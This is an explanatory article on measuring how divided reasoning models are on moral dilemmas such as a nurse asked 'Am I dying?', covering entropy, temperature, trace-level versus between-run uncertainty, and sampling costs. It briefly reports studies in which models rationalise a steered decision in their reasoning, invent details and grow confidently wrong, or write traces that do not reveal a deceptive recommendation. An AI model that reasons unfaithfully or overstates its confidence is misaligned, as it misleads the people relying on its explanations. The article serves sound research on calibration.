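# Measuring moral uncertainty in reasoning models after extended chain-of-thought

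## What is being measured when a model reasons about a dilemma

People increasingly bring moral and interpersonal problems to large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 2026). Moral uncertainty here means how divided a model's judgment is between the available answers. A model that gives opposite advice on different runs is uncertain, however firm each reply sounds. Researchers measure this uncertainty by giving models dilemmas and examining the probabilities behind their replies. This is harder with the newest models because they write out a long stretch of reasoning first, and by the time they answer, the probability on the answer is often close to 1.

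The number matters because a firm recommendation can hide a close call. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) put kidney-allocation dilemmas to people and to models. The people often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, while the models hesitated little, which could convey more confidence than human decision-makers express. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people on 20 dilemmas. In 60% of the dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of the respondents chose the rule-breaking action. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models landed in that middle band in at most 20% of them. (A split among 132 people is not the same thing as hesitation inside one person, so the comparison is rough.)

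### The nurse's dilemma

One case serves as the example throughout. A patient in palliative care has a few weeks to live and does not know it. The family has asked the staff not to tell the patient. The patient asks the nurse directly, "Am I dying?" The nurse can (A) tell the truth or (B) respect the family's wish and withhold it.

Clinicians often face this dilemma. Casellas, Guirro and Perini (2026), in *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, interviewed 18 Brazilian physicians, and families who blocked disclosure were the most common source of moral conflict, coming up seven times. *Real-world ethics in palliative care*, a systematic review, found truth-telling among the reported ethical challenges in 10 of 13 studies. The nurses in *Lack of Truth-Telling in Palliative Care and Its Effects among Nurses* feared betraying their patients' trust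 when doctors or relatives demanded silence. The interviews show that there is a real pull towards withholding the news, but none of these studies shows that clinicians are evenly divided. The Brazilian physicians recognised the patient's right to know, and it would be unsurprising if a model leaned towards telling.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In the book's simplified example with four candidate words, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for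 the next one.

Picking can work in two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would follow about a third of the time. Temperature, written τ, adjusts the draw by dividing every logit before the softmax:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

Here u(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens j. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. In the textbook's example, the probability of the most likely word rises from .44 to .59 at τ = 0.5 and to .95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10 it falls to .27, close to the .25 it would have if four words were equally likely.

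Sampling temperature (τ) can mislead anyone measuring a model's uncertainty, because it changes how often the model gives each answer without changing the model itself. Suppose a model that answers immediately with a single letter assigns probability 0.65 to A (tell) and 0.35 to B (withhold) in the nurse's case. A hundred runs would give about 65 A's at τ = 1, about 78 at τ = 0.5, and nearly 100 at τ = 0.1. Greedy decoding would give A every time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at τ = 0.4, where the same model would give about 82 A's, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those from a study run at τ = 1.

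### Entropy

Entropy condenses a set of probabilities into one number for how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum is over the possible verdicts a, and the base-2 logarithm gives the entropy in bits. With two verdicts, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 65/35 split has 0.93, a 99/1 split has 0.08, and a certain verdict has 0.

The scale is very flat around an even split. Moving from a coin toss to a clear 65/35 lean lowers the score by only 0.07 bits, so small differences near the top of the scale can reflect sizeable differences in leaning. The score also doesn't show direction, since 65/35 for telling and 65/35 for withholding score the same. Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) make this point about direction in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* and argue for keeping the whole set of probabilities.

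Entropy scores also depend on the scale used. An even split between two verdicts scores 1 in bits, but 0.69 in papers that use natural logarithms. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sorted verdicts into five categories and divided the entropy by its maximum for five, so the same split scores about 0.43 on their scale. Their averages over 15 repeated verdicts per scenario ran from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. These averages would understate the models' uncertainty if read as bits on a two-way choice.

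### What a reasoning model does differently

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. The chain of thought from one run is called a trace, and the option the model finally picks is called its verdict.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of its reasoning model R1, with one reward for right answers and another for putting the thinking between a pair of tags. With only these rewards, the responses grew longer and the answers improved as training went on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adds that the model came to reconsider what it had already written, often after phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". For R1 itself, DeepSeek added example chains of thought and a later round of training on human preferences, but the main reward depended on answers that could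 be checked. The nurse's case has no such answer, so a model presumably works through it in a way it learned from problems that do.

A model generates its reasoning trace token by token, the same way it generates its final answer. *what is reasoning* shows the format of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which one marker opens the trace, another opens the final answer, and a parser sends the two to different places. Because the trace is generated this way, chance affects every word of it. On one run, the trace for the nurse's case may start with the patient's direct question, and on another with the family's knowledge of the patient. What follows builds on whichever came first.

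According to OpenAI's developer guide, a reasoning trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI hides the raw text from users but lets them set how much effort the model spends on reasoning. It rejects requests to set that effort to none for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so researchers cannot use the setting to get an immediate answer from either model to compare with the one it gives after reasoning.

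### Three numbers that could all be the model's uncertainty

The question "How unsure is a reasoning model about the nurse?" has at least three answers. The table gives one possible set of answers, with invented figures.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | Tell / withhold | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning before reasoning | Ask for a verdict with no trace at all | 80 / 20 | 0.72 |
| Answer probability given the trace | Leave one finished trace in the context and read the probability of each verdict | 99 / 1 | 0.08 |
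| Verdict distribution | Let the model reason afresh many times and count the verdicts | 65 / 35 | 0.93 |

A model can be almost certain of its verdict at the end of every run and still reach different verdicts across runs. Suppose that 65 of every 100 traces conclude in favor of telling and 35 in favor of withholding, and that each finished trace leaves the model 99% sure of its own conclusion. Anyone who reads the probability at the end of a single run will see 99% and conclude that the question is settled, even though more than a third of the runs end in favor of withholding.

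The notation of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues makes the relation exact. Write q for the question, c for a complete trace and a for a verdict. A trace has a probability P(c | q), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Given the trace, a verdict has a probability P(a | q, c). The verdict distribution averages the second over the first:

P(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) · P(a | q, c)

The sum runs over every trace the model might write. In the example, the probability of telling is 0.65 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.01, or about 0.65. The next section covers how the entropy of P(a | q) divides into a part within traces and a part between them.

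The answer probability given the trace is the easiest of the three to get, provided the model's owner exposes token probabilities. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a typical method, which appends a fixed answer prefix to the trace, lets the model complete the answer greedily, and takes the lowest probability among the answer's tokens as the certainty. Using the minimum means that one uncertain digit is enough to lower the certainty of a numerical answer. When the answer is one letter, A or B, the certainty is the probability of that letter.

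In normal use, a reasoning model never acts on the leaning it has before it reasons. When a direct answer is unavailable, researchers with access to the model's internals can look for the leaning there. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one method for yes/no questions. Researchers record the network's activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, average them separately for questions the model ends up answering "yes" and "no", and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then test whether the position of new questions' activations along that direction predicts the final answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe of this general kind on decisions about whether to call a software tool. In some cases the probe could detect the decision before the model had produced any reasoning tokens.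 When they pushed the activations along the decision direction, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalised the flip in its reasoning trace.

If models handled dilemmas the way they handle tool calls, the reasoning trace would mostly elaborate a choice already made, and the model's initial leaning would be close to the verdict distribution. This is a conjecture, because the tool-call experiment included no moral questions. Even a probe that predicts the verdict well does not necessarily give a probability for it.

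"The model's view before reasoning" could mean two things that can differ widely. One is the leaning in the table, the answer a model gives with no chance to think. The other comes from Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, who define a distribution over answers at every point in a trace. At the start of the trace, before any reasoning is written, this is the verdict distribution, because it averages over all the reasoning that could follow.

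### No answer key

The correct answer to 47 × 83, an example from *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), is 3,901 no matter how long a model reasons. A researcher can give a model a thousand such problems, take all the answers it gave with 90% confidence, and check whether about nine in ten are right. If only seven in ten are, the researcher can conclude that the model is overconfident without taking a philosophical position.

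If a model puts 99% on telling in the nurse's case, no one can check whether 99% was too high, because there is no list of correct verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that "correctness" is undefined in normative judgment, so one cannot dismiss a model's variation as error around a true answer. Variation between runs might be noise, or it might accurately reflect a question on which good reasons conflict, and the entropy is the same in both cases.

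The lack of a correct answer also limits which tools can be used. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, who worked on mathematics and science questions, sort traces by what happens to the correct answer. A "rescue" starts badly but ends with the correct answer in the lead, while an "escape" loses the correct answer. Those labels don't apply to the nurse's case. Their other measures still do, since how often the leading answer changes, or when it stops changing, can be computed without knowing which answer is right. But those measures only describe the model's movement. Judging whether a given amount of movement or spread is appropriate requires another kind of check, which a later section addresses.

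### The definitions of 2023

The standard vocabulary for measuring moral uncertainty in language models predates reasoning models. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models a survey of two-option scenarios, 687 with an obvious answer and 680 without one. In one of the hard scenarios, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die.

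They defined the action likelihood of an option as the total probability of all the replies that amount to choosing it:

P(a | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every token sequence s that means a

Here x is the scenario with its two options. "A", "(A)" and "I would tell the patient" would all count as telling the patient. Since nobody can list every possible reply, the sum was estimated by drawing M replies at temperature 1, mapping each to an option, and taking the fraction of replies for each option. The action entropy is the entropy of those fractions.

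Because wording affects the answers, Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms: three templates (one includes the instruction "Respond solely with A or B"), each with the options in both orders. They drew ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the others. Averaging over the forms gives the marginal action likelihood, and its entropy is the marginal action entropy. This entropy can be high even when a model answers each form consistently. A model that always picks the option listed first would tell the patient in three forms and withhold in the other three, so its marginal entropy would be one bit, the same as for a coin toss. They therefore also reported the average entropy within forms and a measure of agreement between forms. Where a model gave no valid reply to a form, they set the likelihood to 0.5, so consistent refusal is recorded as an even split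 between the two actions.

Most of the 28 models were highly uncertain on the ambiguous scenarios. A few, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, averaged a marginal entropy of 0.7, which corresponds to roughly an 80/20 split. Sauter and Schirmer applied the same likelihood measure to 22 later models on a subset of the ambiguous scenarios and found that newer releases were more decisive, mostly in favour of keeping the rule.

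All of this assumes a model that answers immediately. Without a trace, the leaning before reasoning, the probability at the end and the verdict distribution are the same number, so researchers in 2023 didn't have to say which they meant. In principle, the definition extends to reasoning models if the sequence s includes the trace, and the sum then becomes the verdict distribution. Reading the probability of "A" at the moment of answering was a harmless shortcut when the answer came first, but with a reasoning model it gives the answer probability given one trace.

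Sauter and Schirmer avoided the problem by switching reasoning off in the models that offered it, to keep them comparable. When they switched it on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, average likelihoods moved by no more than 2.5 percentage points, with one exception. This suggests that the average leaning is fairly stable, but it is not evidence about spread, because averages over scenarios can hide opposite movements. If reasoning turned half of the 50/50 scenarios into near-certain "tell" and the other half into near-certain "withhold", the mean would stay the same while the uncertainty nearly disappeared. Detecting this requires measuring each scenario separately and deciding at which of the trace's several thousand tokens to take the reading.

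## Why the final answer looks almost certain after long reasoning

The high answer probability at the end of a trace comes largely from what is in the model's context at that point and has little to do with the dilemma.

When a model answers the nurse's dilemma immediately, it predicts the verdict from the question and the two options, but after reasoning it also uses the whole trace. Suppose the trace ends, "She asked directly, and a lie now would cost her the chance to say goodbye, so the nurse should tell her." A person who had never thought about palliative care could read that sentence and fill in A. The probability on A measures how well A fits the trace. If the trace had ended with a case for respecting the family's wish, the probability on B would be just as high.

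Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. It is implicit because a trace that converges on one conclusion is enough to produce it, even if the trace never states the answer.

A model can look almost certain of an answer even when it gives a different answer to the same question more often. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that reasons when prompted but has no special training for it, 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. For each run, Bahuguna recorded the margin between the log-probability of the letter the model gave and that of the most probable other letter. Runs that went against the most common answer to their question still had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), or odds of about 700 million to one. At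 least three-quarters of these runs had margins above 10 nats, or 22,000 to one. The result covers only one model because the data for a planned second model failed Bahuguna's comparability rule.

### Splitting the entropy in two

The uncertainty that disappears from the final token is still present elsewhere, and we can locate it using the notation of the previous section. H(a | q) is the entropy of the verdict distribution, and H(a | q, c) is the entropy of the verdict once a particular trace c is in the context.

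The link between them is the mutual information between trace and verdict, which measures how much the trace reveals about the verdict:

I(a; c | q) = Σ P(c | q) Σ P(a | q, c) log₂ [ P(a | q, c) / P(a | q) ]

The outer sum runs over traces and the inner sum over verdicts. For each trace, the inner sum measures how far the probabilities after that trace are from the overall verdict distribution. If no trace made a difference, every ratio would be 1, so every logarithm and the mutual information would be 0.

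The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the formula splits into two pieces. The piece with log₂ P(a | q, c) is minus the average entropy given the trace. In the other piece, log₂ P(a | q) is the same for every trace, so the sum over traces can come first. Summing P(c | q) · P(a | q, c) over traces gives P(a | q), which turns this piece into −Σ P(a | q) log₂ P(a | q), the entropy of the verdict distribution. The mutual information is therefore the total entropy minus the average entropy given the trace, and rearranging gives:

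H(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) · H(a | q, c) + I(a; c | q)

For any model and any question, the average entropy of the verdict given a finished trace can't exceed the entropy of the verdict distribution across traces, because mutual information is never negative. A single trace may leave the model with higher entropy than that distribution, but on average, entropy measured after a finished trace doesn't overstate the model's uncertainty and usually understates it.

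If the model has ten equally likely traces for the nurse's case, six might leave it with probability 0.99 on telling and the other four with 0.99 on withholding.

- The overall probability of telling is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, and the entropy of a 0.598/0.402 split is 0.97 bits.
- Each finished trace leaves a 0.99/0.01 split, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the average over the ten is also 0.08.
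- The difference, 0.89 bits, is the mutual information. This is the between-trace spread, and no single run shows any of it.

More than nine-tenths of the model's uncertainty about the nurse lies between runs in this example. Other models could have the same total, or the same reading at the end of a run, and be in quite different states:

| Ten traces for the nurse's case | Total entropy (bits) | Average within a trace | Between traces |
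|---|---|---|---|
| Six end at 0.99 for telling, four at 0.99 for withholding | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| All ten end at 0.99 for telling | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| All ten end at 0.60 for telling | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

A single run that ends at 0.99 for telling could come from either the first model or the second. The third model is as divided as the first, but its final probabilities still show the doubt, so one run is enough to detect it. Conditioning on a trace produces a confident answer when the trace reaches a conclusion, and reasoning models rarely stop before reaching one.

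The same identity is standard in machine learning, where it serves a different purpose. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) states it for a collection of possible networks, with the network's parameters in place of the trace. There, the first term is called aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data) and the second epistemic uncertainty (ignorance about which network is right). Those labels don't automatically apply to the nurse's case, because it involves one fixed network whose traces differ by chance.

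### Confidence rises for wrong answers too

If the final answer's probability after reasoning mostly reflects agreement with the trace, it should rise about as much when the trace is wrong as when it is right. Testing this requires questions with an answer key, so the evidence comes from mathematics, factual questions and pictures rather than ethics.

In one experiment on vision-language models, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through problems from MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. At each token position in a finished trace, they kept the text up to that point, added the tag that opens the answer, and measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave. They then subtracted the probability of that answer with no reasoning. The difference grew as the trace went on, and the curves for traces ending in correct and wrong answers stayed close together.

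If the probability of the final answer rises equally for right and wrong answers, it is little help in telling them apart. Welch and colleagues measured how well confidence separates the two with the prediction rejection ratio. They discarded a model's answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracked how quickly the error rate fell. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. On MathVista, ordering answers by probability scored 0.432 for the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly and 0.011 for the version trained to reason, although accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3%. Ordering them by agreement among ten separate runs scored 0.345 for the direct version and 0.767 for the reasoning version.

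Monte Carlo sequence entropy, one of the measures in the study, samples ten answers but scores each by its own probability, without checking whether the answers match. It therefore estimates the first term of the decomposition and leaves out the second. Its value for the reasoning-trained model was 0.036. In the nurse example, each of the ten runs would give its answer a probability of about 99%, so the measure would be 0.08 bits.

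Welch and colleagues also tested this explanation on OK-VQA, a set of open-ended questions about photographs. They took 3,900 cases in which the model's answer appeared in its trace, replaced each appearance with a placeholder, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, however, masking the answer raised the ratio only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning, so explicit mentions explain at most a small part of the effect there. Moral traces may be more like the mathematical ones, since the overall argument conveys their conclusion as much as any one word does.

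In a last test, Welch and colleagues asked the model to reason and answer several times within one conversation, keeping all its earlier traces and answers in the context. On 200 MathVista problems, the model was noticeably uncertain about its first answer, but after one more round the probability of the answer was close to 1. They attribute this to the model's tendency to repeat itself rather than to any gain in accuracy. In the nurse's case, asking "Are you sure? Think again" in the same conversation is therefore no substitute for a fresh run.

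Text-only models show the same inflation. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions on 57 subjects, once asking for the letter alone and once asking for step-by-step reasoning first. Every model put a higher average probability on its chosen option after reasoning. On the questions where a model chose the same option both ways, its accuracy was by definition unchanged, yet the gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened for all seven. One of the 57 subjects is moral disputes. There, reasoning barely changed accuracy and sometimes lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose markedly. (The subject has an answer key, so its questions are not dilemmas in the sense used here.)

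Fu and colleagues found that confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, while Welch and colleagues found about the same rise for both. The two results may be compatible, because models start out more confident in their correct answers, which leaves less room for that confidence to rise.

The final answer's agreement with the reasoning trace doesn't fully explain its high probability. In one example from Fu and colleagues, a model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. Its reasoning treated every option it discussed as a symptom, including the one it chose, yet it gave that choice a probability about 10 points higher than it did without reasoning. In another example, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong answer with 94% probability, compared with 99% or more after sound reasoning. These are two selected cases, but they suggest that the final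 probability can rise without support from the trace and can still reflect a little doubt.

### Where the signal survives

The effect differed sharply between the three models tested in *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026), all of which write a thinking block before they answer. Singal gave them 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, designed to elicit false "yes" answers, to test whether entropy at the answer token could flag those errors.

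The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well entropy separates false "yes" answers from correct ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every false "yes" has higher entropy than every correct one.

| Model | Writes a thinking block | AUROC of answer entropy | False "yes" answers |
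|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Never | 0.899 | 51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Always | 0.492 | 34 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Nearly always | 0.716 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | On about half the questions | 0.675 | 40 |

Answer entropy fell to chance for the thinking version of Qwen but stayed useful for GLM, which also reasons before nearly every answer. The result for InternVL3 is less clear. Answer entropy scored 0.602 on the questions where the model did think, but that score is based on only 17 false answers.

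Singal explains the collapse using the conditional entropy above. When the thinking block z settles the answer a to question x, H(a | x, z) is near zero, so the signal has almost no variation to use. GLM's training may encourage it to answer while still undecided. It left about 1% of questions without a clear answer, compared with 22% for Qwen. That explanation is a conjecture, and the scores are based on a few dozen errors per model.

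The questions matter as well as the training. On a harder set of 951 questions about illusions, charts and edited images, the same thinking version of Qwen scored 0.662. Collapse is common, but it depends on the model and on how fully the trace can settle the question, so it can't be assumed for a contested dilemma without checking the specific model.

Singal ran all the models with greedy decoding, so each question got one trace and the experiment could not measure uncertainty between traces. Singal suggests that sampling at a temperature above zero might restore the signal. The decomposition implies that this requires resampling the whole trace. In the nurse example, redrawing only the answer letter after a fixed trace would give the same verdict 99 times out of 100, while redrawing the trace would expose the 0.89 bits of between-trace uncertainty.

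The two versions of Qwen differ in training as well as in whether they think. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, removed that difference by using Qwen3, a text-only model that can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight answers to each of 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, then fitted a rule that predicted correctness from six signals, including the log-probability of the answer. At 8 billion parameters, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with thinking on, so after reasoning, a higher log-probability lowered the predicted chance that the answer was correct. At 32 billion parameters, the weight was negative in both modes, so there was no reversal. Each weight reflects only what log-probability adds to the other five signals, so the reversal at 8 billion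 parameters is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Althoubi also compared two measures that are both called entropy. The entropy of the answer tokens had an AUROC that ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 within a single model, depending on the benchmark. The entropy of the eight sampled answers had an AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 across models. With thinking on, however, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be the same wrong answer in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model. Reasoning can therefore reduce the spread between runs without making the model right, so a low spread does not prove that a question is settled.

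### Longer reasoning and firmer answers

The probability also changes within a single trace. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting*, tracked this change on mathematics and science problems. After each paragraph of reasoning, they appended the marker that closes the thinking and measured the entropy of the next token. The entropy started high, fell, and levelled off at about the point where accuracy stopped improving, sometimes within the first 10 to 20% of the allotted tokens.

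Once a model has settled on an answer, further reasoning mostly wastes tokens if it can solve the problem, but can do harm if it lacks the necessary knowledge. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions with different amounts of reasoning, and told most of them to say "I don't know" when unsure. When they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, 95% of its new wrong answers on one benchmark came from questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and arrived at "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

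Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and looked for it in the position of the wrong answer within the trace. On average, the answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, where it also recurred more often afterwards. Part of this shift comes from trace length, since the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long and the wrong answer actually appeared later in tokens. But on these averages, the text written after its first appearance grew more than tenfold, and the invented details fill that text.

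This fits with another finding by Welch and colleagues, that the final answer is more probable the more often the trace mentions it, even when it is wrong. It seems to conflict with their finding that longer traces go with lower confidence, but the studies made different comparisons. Harder questions draw longer traces and leave more doubt, whereas asking for more reasoning on the same question tends to make the model surer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every depth of reasoning, their confidence became less accurate as depth increased. From low to high effort, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

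A contested dilemma resembles the factual cases in that the model has no calculation to check. Writing more about the nurse's case adds arguments but no test that could overturn the first one. If the pattern carries over, a trace that leans towards telling early on would accumulate reasons for telling, and the final probability would be high partly because the lean appeared early. This is only a prediction for moral questions, since the evidence comes from questions about dates and names.

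### How little has been measured on contested questions

Few researchers have measured the final-answer probability of a text-only reasoning model on moral dilemmas. The existing work comes close from several directions.

The nearest case is *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which had two text-only models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, reason about a moral scenario and then read each decision at a forced "Answer:". In the control condition, the models did a non-moral task of the same length instead. Moral deliberation cut the norm-violating choice to about 0.3 of the control level on Llama-3.1 and about 0.7 on OLMo-3, so the content of the reasoning moved the answer, not just its length. These figures measure how far the choice moved, not how close to certainty it ended. OLMo-3 also finished its reasoning within the 512-token limit in only 8% of runs, so most of its readings come from interrupted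 traces.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) recorded model confidence above 0.9 after reasoning on honesty dilemmas, even where raters who read the trace could predict a deceptive recommendation no better than chance. Outside ethics, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the content of the trace accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy on language questions that divide human annotators.

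Two other studies of moral judgment do not measure how reasoning changes the probabilities of a model's answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compares first-token probabilities on 78 moral dilemmas before and after an attempt to influence the model. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched thinking on and off in five frontier models over 100 moral scenarios and compared the verdicts, which can stay the same even when the probabilities behind them change a lot.

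The clearest before-and-after comparison on a subjective question comes from models rating emotions in videos. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) used a five-point scale and measured how much of the probability went to the most likely rating. With thinking enabled, that share was very close to 1 for nearly every video in all three reasoning models tested. With little or no thinking, the same models spread their probability across several ratings. Reasonable people differ on emotion ratings, so this is probably the best available hint of what would happen with the nurse, although rating a face in a video is not making a moral judgment.

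Limited access to models explains some of the gap. The measurement needs the probability of each option at the answer token, after a complete reasoning trace. Bahuguna tried three reasoning models through hosted services on a small budget and could not evaluate any of them, for a different reason each time. Althoubi reports that one provider accepted the instruction to turn thinking off but returned the same output either way. All three models have downloadable weights, so a researcher with enough hardware could run the nurse's case on them.

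## Sampling many traces and counting the verdicts

When a model ends every run with a confident verdict, its uncertainty shows only in the differences between runs. Running the model many times on the same dilemma and counting the verdicts measures this uncertainty directly. This works even for models whose owners hide token probabilities.

### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt, including the order of the options and the reasoning setting.
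2. Send it N times as separate requests, with nothing from earlier runs in the context, and let each trace run to its own end.
3. For each run, record the verdict, or the fact that the model refused or would not choose. Record the date and the number of reasoning tokens too.
4. Divide each verdict's count by N to estimate the verdict distribution, and put an interval around the estimate.
5. Compute the entropy of the fractions and correct it for the size of the sample.

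Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used much of this method on a large scale, sending 1.35 million requests about twenty dilemmas to ten frontier models. Each request was fresh and sent at temperature 1. In one part of the study, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and judge models then classified each reply as choosing one course of action, choosing the other, or making no clear commitment. Judges from two model families both found a commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and they disagreed only about whether some replies committed at all. That distinction matters in the nurse's case, where a model might answer that the nurse should first ask the patient how much she wants to know.

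Fixing the prompt keeps the runs comparable, but the count describes only one wording. Huang also had the models rate the dilemmas on numerical scales under many equivalent wordings. About a tenth of the variation across wordings was noise between repeats, and the rest came from the wording itself. Sampling more traces on one wording can't average out that effect. It is better to spread the traces over several forms of the prompt, as Scherrer and colleagues did, and keep a separate count for each.

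### How many traces

Small samples often miss disagreement. If a model chooses telling in 70% of runs and not telling in the rest, three runs will all give the same verdict with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37.

| True split | All 3 agree | All 5 agree | All 10 agree | All 20 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 70/30 | 37% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90/10 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
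| 95/5 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The Wilson interval is a good choice for the estimated share p̂ because it still has a sensible width when every verdict agrees:

[ p̂ + z²/2N ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N² ) ] / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

Twenty identical verdicts leave room for another verdict in up to 16% of runs, and a hundred identical verdicts leave room for about 4%.

The compute this takes depends on the length of the traces. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 3,100 tokens per trace for Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. Moral traces may be much shorter. In Huang's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting used a median of 656 reasoning tokens. The table assumes that the model chooses telling in 65% of the traces.

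| Traces | 95% interval for telling | Tokens at 656 a trace | Tokens at 3,100 a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% to 82% | 13,000 | 62,000 |
| 100 | 55% to 74% | 66,000 | 310,000 |
| 400 | 60% to 70% | 262,000 | 1,240,000 |

Twenty traces are enough to show that a model has not settled on one answer to a question. If the model reaches the minority verdict in 14% of runs, twenty traces have a 95% chance of including it. They can't show which verdict is more common when the split is 65/35, which takes about a hundred traces.

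*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a price of $8 per million output tokens for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. At that price, a hundred traces on one prompt cost about $0.50 to $2.50. Running all 680 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues in six forms, with a hundred traces each, would cost roughly $2,100 to $10,000. A cheaper plan is to draw twenty traces for every dilemma and add more where the verdicts split, though about one in eight dilemmas with a 90/10 split will look unanimous after the first twenty.

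### Correcting the entropy

Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) prove in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* that entropy computed directly from the counts is too low on average. This happens because the entropy curve is flat near an even split and steep near certainty. Suppose a model's true split is 70/30, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. A sample that comes out 50/50 overstates this by 0.12 bits, while one that comes out 90/10 understates it by 0.41. With five traces, the estimate for this model averages 0.71 bits.

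The simplest repair is the Miller–Madow correction, which adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows:

H(corrected) = H(counts) + (K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here K is the number of possible verdicts, and the factor ln 2 converts the result to bits. With two verdicts, the correction is 0.72/N, or 0.14 bits for five traces and 0.007 for a hundred. At five traces, the correction is as large as the entropy difference between an even split and a 72/28 split.

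*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sets K to the number of different answers in the sample, so a unanimous sample gets no correction, even though it may need one most. With this rule, the five-trace estimate above still averages only 0.83 bits. Setting K to 2 from the start fixes this, but it gives a slightly positive entropy estimate for a model that always answers the same way. It can also push the estimate for an even sample slightly above 1 bit, so it needs a cap.

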